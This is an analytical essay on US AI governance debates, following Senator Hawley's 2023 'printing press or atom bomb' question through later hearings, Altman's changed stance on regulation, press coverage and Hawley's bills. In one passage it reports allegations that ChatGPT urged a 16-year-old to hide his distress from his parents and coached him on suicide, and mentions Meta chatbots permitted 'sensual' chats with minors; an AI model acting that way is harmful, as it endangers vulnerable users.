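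In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) accept that chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but they point to reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips to China. They add that even one old atom bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI system depends on how good it is. They look to bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration as models for regulation, as Marcus did.

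An inspector would also have trouble knowing what to look for. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, but that nothing equivalent exists for the abilities of an AI model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that independent testing can show whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. It also answers the objection that AI is only software by pointing out that training takes enormously expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. That answer is good for a model still in training but much weaker once somebody has released the model.

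A finished model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it, which no one can do with uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the spread is irreversible. They do not expect companies to keep their weights from a determined superpower, and aim only to keep them from terrorists and other rogue groups.

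Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the barrier to building a capable model, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute paper. A computing-power threshold that covers every dangerous model one year could therefore miss equally dangerous ones a few years later. Altman had said the threshold might have to come down, but each reduction would give the agency more developers to watch.

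Meanwhile, Chinese developers have released capable models, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Durbin had feared something much like this from abroad. Graham's agency could revoke OpenAI's license, but companies all over the world would still have their copies of the Chinese models.

Altman's argument about chips still has some force for the newest and largest models, which only a few companies can build. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They accept that a short delay can help defenders prepare, and they do not object much to voluntary testing before release. But they would put most of the effort into protecting hospitals, power grids and schools from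 attack and into screening orders for synthetic DNA, since these defenses work regardless of who built the model. They admit that the US government is not good at this kind of patient work, which needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies.

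## How the question was used after the hearing

Reporters quoted Hawley's question that week, but few people seem to have quoted it since. Both comparisons were already common, so later speakers who mentioned the press or the bomb may not have been borrowing from Hawley, and most gave no sign that they were.

### The first reactions

Gizmodo put both of Hawley's comparisons in its headline. It reported that Hawley thought language models could evolve in "one of two extremely different directions," and ended its quotation at the words "atom bomb." Courthouse News, in *Senate grills leader at ChatGPT outfit on risks of AI proliferation*, quoted him a little further, up to the consequences that still haunt us, then turned to Altman's hope for a printing press moment. Both outlets presented the two possibilities but left out what Hawley said afterward, that he did not know the answer and that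 it was partly up to Americans to write it.

Gizmodo also wrote that Graham had echoed the talk of atom bombs even though all three witnesses played down the doomsday scenarios. That is roughly fair to the witnesses but unfair to Graham, who had mentioned the bomb to lead into a discussion of power plants and permits.

Other outlets reported only Altman's use of the comparison. CNN opened with his "printing press moment" and did not mention Hawley. Mind Matters' *“A Printing Press Moment” in History* (2023) reported that Altman had called AI a printing press moment, omitting his "can be" and his condition that people work together. Altman was the focus of coverage that week. The night before the hearing, he had demonstrated ChatGPT to more than 60 House members over dinner. Ro Khanna, whose district includes Silicon Valley, told CNN that Altman's most helpful contribution at the dinner was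 "ramping down the hype."

In *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, an episode of the public radio program On the Media, which covers the press, host Brooke Gladstone called the hearing "one of the best AI marketing campaigns ever." Her guest Will Oremus, a technology reporter at The Washington Post, agreed. He said an executive who warns that his product could destroy the world, and then offers to help prevent it, is striking "a hero pose." Oremus complained that the senators had dwelt on AI someday becoming too smart and neglected the harm from today's systems, which he thought people would trust with tasks the systems did badly. He pointed out that Altman welcomed some rules but not others, such as liability for a chatbot's bad advice.

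Neither of them mentioned Hawley's question, but their complaint about marketing applies to it. Both of his comparisons make AI sound impressive, since even the atom bomb was a huge breakthrough. But Oremus exaggerated how speculative the hearing was, because Marcus's examples of harmful chatbots had all come from systems already in use.

People who worry about AI causing human extinction had nearly the opposite complaint. One online commentator wrote that the opening statements showed that nobody involved cared about existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival) or was likely even aware of them. A reader called this a significant overstatement and quoted Hawley's question in full. The reader admitted that Hawley had not used the term, but said he plainly thought AI might be an invention on the level of the atom bomb. The reader took this as pretty good, though not decisive, evidence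 that Hawley would agree, if asked, that AI could cause something like extinction.

The reader was right that Hawley had a catastrophe in mind, but his words don't go as far as extinction. The atom bomb destroyed two cities and left the rest of humanity worried that it would be used again. Hawley's remark that its consequences "continue to haunt us" assumes that people survived. People also decide whether to drop a bomb, whereas those who fear extinction from AI are often thinking of a system that nobody controls. The question shows that at least one senator took very large harms seriously. Ten weeks later, it became clearer what sort of harm he feared most.

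### The next two hearings

The subcommittee met again on July 25, 2023. This time Blumenthal spoke openly about "potentially even human extinction" in his opening statement. Hawley spoke next and, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, named a different "true nightmare," which was about who would hold power. He asked people to imagine AI in the hands of one, two or three corporations that were "basically governments unto themselves," along with the US government and foreign powers.

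Hawley did not repeat the comparison to the printing press or the atom bomb in his opening statement or his questions to the witnesses. He asked a new question, "will Congress actually do anything?" He and Blumenthal had recently introduced a bill to let Americans sue AI companies, and he said that rights on paper meant nothing to people who could not enforce them in court.

Others at the July hearing also made nuclear comparisons. *Oppenheimer*, the film about the physicist who led the work on the first atom bomb, had opened four days earlier, and Blumenthal was reading a biography of him. Blumenthal said he could not think about AI without thinking of nuclear bombs and atomic energy. But he also took some encouragement from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb, which he saw as proof that people could do things that had seemed unthinkable.

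Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a point about forecasting in his written testimony by recalling that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine." Russell also told the senators that the designers of nuclear plants once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years. The standard later rose to a million years and then to 10 million, because engineers came to understand their materials and designs. He thought researchers were only in the "infant stages" of understanding AI systems that well. His example lends some support to Graham's comparison with reactors, but it suggests that an AI regulator would have much less knowledge to rely on.

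Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, used the bomb to argue against releasing powerful models for anyone to download. He quoted his colleague Geoffrey Hinton: "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" Blumenthal called the comparison apt. It assumes that a downloadable model could be as dangerous as a bomb, which is what the two sides disagree about. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the open models released so far carried fairly limited risks, but that he worried about the next two or three years.

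Hawley again did not mention the printing press or the atom bomb on September 12, when he said that some of what he was learning about AI was "exhilarating" and some of it "horrifying." Blumenthal compared AI to nuclear proliferation, where the United States works with its adversaries on safety but stops American companies from helping their weapons programs. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that AI had no chokepoint like the ones in nuclear technology. If foreign customers could not buy American chips, he said, they would buy others, and programmers would start writing software for those chips instead. Export controls would have cost Nvidia sales, so Dally had an interest in opposing them.

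By then Hawley had also softened his opposition to agencies. In September, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal presented a framework that he and Hawley had written together. It called for licensing companies that do high-risk AI development, creating an independent body to oversee them, and letting people sue. Blumenthal had said in July that if the industry came to influence an agency, private lawsuits would be "one very good check" on it.

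### Marcus and Altman in 2025

Marcus (2025), who had testified at the May hearing, quoted Hawley's question in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, written for the hearing's second anniversary, along with lines from Blumenthal, Graham and Altman. Unlike the reporters in 2023, he kept the part about Americans writing the answer, and his argument depends on it. He recalled that he had nearly wept as he walked past the Capitol the evening before he testified, and that almost everyone in the room the next day had seemed to agree on the need to regulate AI. Two years later, he wrote, there was no national or international AI agency, and almost nothing they had discussed had happened.

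Marcus was using the question to accuse Congress of failing to act, so it hardly mattered to him which comparison had turned out to be right. He had wanted an agency, and he judged the two years by that standard. His charge that Congress had passed no meaningful AI regulation was close to true. Congress had just passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, but that law was very different from what the witnesses had discussed.

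Marcus also wrote that the Trump administration's hostility to regulation had drowned out voices like Hawley's. He feared that Congress would block state regulation of AI, which he called "probably our last hope." His assessment was too gloomy, because that summer the Senate struck down a proposal to block such regulation for ten years, and Hawley was one of the proposal's leading opponents.

Marcus was angriest with Altman, who had returned to the Senate eight days earlier, on May 8, for a Commerce Committee hearing about competing with China. In 2023, Altman had called for a licensing agency. Now, according to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. When a senator asked about a federal standards institute setting AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."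 He did want "sensible regulation that does not slow us down."

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, asked whether the plan was for developers not to vet their systems at all. He was probably reading too much into Altman's position, since Altman could oppose a legal requirement and still want OpenAI to test its models. But if the tests are voluntary, nobody outside the company can stop the release of a model that fails them. The main purpose of the license Altman had proposed was to give an outside body that power.

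In his opening remarks Altman recalled his earlier visit, when ChatGPT "was a curiosity," but he did not explain why he had changed his mind. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, suggested some reasons. The hearing was about the race with China, and OpenAI had changed. By the previous summer, half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, and nearly a fifth of the company now worked in sales. Marcus thought that Altman had never meant what he said in 2023, and pointed out that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI law even then. Altman's 2023 plan did exempt the models of the day, but the models of 2025 were much more capable than GPT-4, so by his own reasoning the case for testing them should have grown stronger.

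Altman also made a new comparison, telling the Commerce Committee that AI would be at least as big as the internet and that he wanted what had happened with the internet to happen again. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, had just credited the internet boom to a "light touch" from Washington in the 1990s. Senators in 2023 had drawn the opposite lesson from much the same history, because they had watched social media grow under those rules. After Cruz's remarks, the internet comparison implied that Congress should regulate AI lightly, while the printing press comparison had left open what Congress should do.

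### Hawley's later speeches

Hawley returned to both of his comparisons on September 4, 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, though he did not repeat the question. He spoke about transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including death. He accused the technology industry's leaders of treating it as a kind of religion, and said they hailed AI as the greatest breakthrough "since the Industrial Revolution, maybe the printing press." In 2023 Hawley himself had used the press as an example of a technology that spread power and did good, but in this speech he presented the comparison as a boast by people he distrusted.

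In the speech, Hawley said that every so-called innovation of recent decades had moved power "from us to them," and that AI as currently built would entrench people who were already the most powerful in the world. He called this "only one possible future," so he still thought the outcome was open.

Hawley now made the atom sound much less frightening, and used it roughly as Graham had. Splitting it changed physics, he said, "but nobody expects to run a personal reactor in their basement." He listed it with airplanes, which people may not land in their driveways, and with YouTube, which takes down videos that violate copyright. All three were examples of a society limiting a technology and getting some good out of it.

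The basement reactor is an awkward example for Hawley, however, because the rules that keep reactors out of basements also leave them to governments and large utilities. Similar rules for AI might make it safer but still leave it with the few companies whose power worries him most. Four days after the speech, Hawley's office published excerpts in *ICYMI* (2025). It left out both the printing press and the atom, as it had after the 2023 hearing.

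In June 2026 Hawley spoke at a gala held by American Compass, a conservative economic policy group. He said that AI, left to itself, would "gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen," according to his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026). He told Republicans that they could be the party of the boardroom or of the worker and the small town.

Five days later, Hawley's office reprinted an essay he had written for The Free Press, an online publication. In *Hawley Op-Ed*, Hawley (2026) wrote that many people debating whether AI was good or bad were "asking the wrong questions." He called AI a tool, "not inherently a blessing or a curse," and said its effect on working people would depend on the choices Americans made now. This is close to what Montgomery had told him in 2023. Hawley nearly withdrew the first half of his own question but kept the second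 half, about who gets to write the answer.

His examples had also become more local. He described Festus, Missouri, a city of about 14,000, where the council approved a $6 billion AI data center and voters then voted out every incumbent who was up for reelection. He wrote that the most dangerous frontier of AI was "your child's bedroom," not the boardroom or the battlefield, and cited Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of confiding in ChatGPT. Raine's parents say that the chatbot urged him not to tell them and coached him on how to kill himself.

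### His bills and a critic

Hawley's 2023 preference for lawsuits continues most clearly in the AI LEAD Act, which he and Durbin introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he introduced with Blumenthal the same month, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing them. The department also maintains the country's nuclear warheads, though Hawley may or may not have had his atom bomb comparison in mind when he chose it.

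The GUARD Act would instead impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit children sexually or coach them toward self-harm. Hawley had been moving toward such a bill since September 2023, when he told Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig," and pressed him to raise the minimum age for the company's chatbot from 13. Smith talked about algebra tutors and would not commit to a higher age.

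The GUARD Act has also gone further than the other two. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 in April 2026, but in June the full Senate had not yet voted on it. Hawley blamed the delay on pressure from technology companies, and in the same essay he reported no committee vote on either of the others.

Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, responded to the essay that month in a radio interview on Chicago's Morning Answer, *Senator Hawley's AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*. She accepted Hawley's worries but said he overestimated how well any elected official could foresee the future or direct a technology. She doubted that the people responsible for $40 trillion of federal debt would manage AI well. She also objected to age checks for chatbots, which the GUARD Act required when Hawley introduced it. She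 said they would mean collecting identity documents or similar data from nearly every adult to identify the children, that thieves would want that data, and that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. She preferred to rely on parents and on companies' own interest in behaving responsibly. As an example, she cited Anthropic, which had let about 200 organizations use a new model to find weaknesses in their own systems before the public could have it.

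Hawley had already given a reply of sorts in his essay, where he wrote that technology companies would not change "unless the law forces them to" and cited a leaked Meta document that had allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with minors. Anthropic's precautions do not answer that argument, because Anthropic cannot make its competitors adopt them.

Melugin's point about foresight is harder for Hawley to answer, because Hawley had said in 2023 that nobody knew how AI would turn out. The point is strongest against the testing bill, which would require officials to decide in advance which dangers to look for, and much weaker against the AI LEAD Act.
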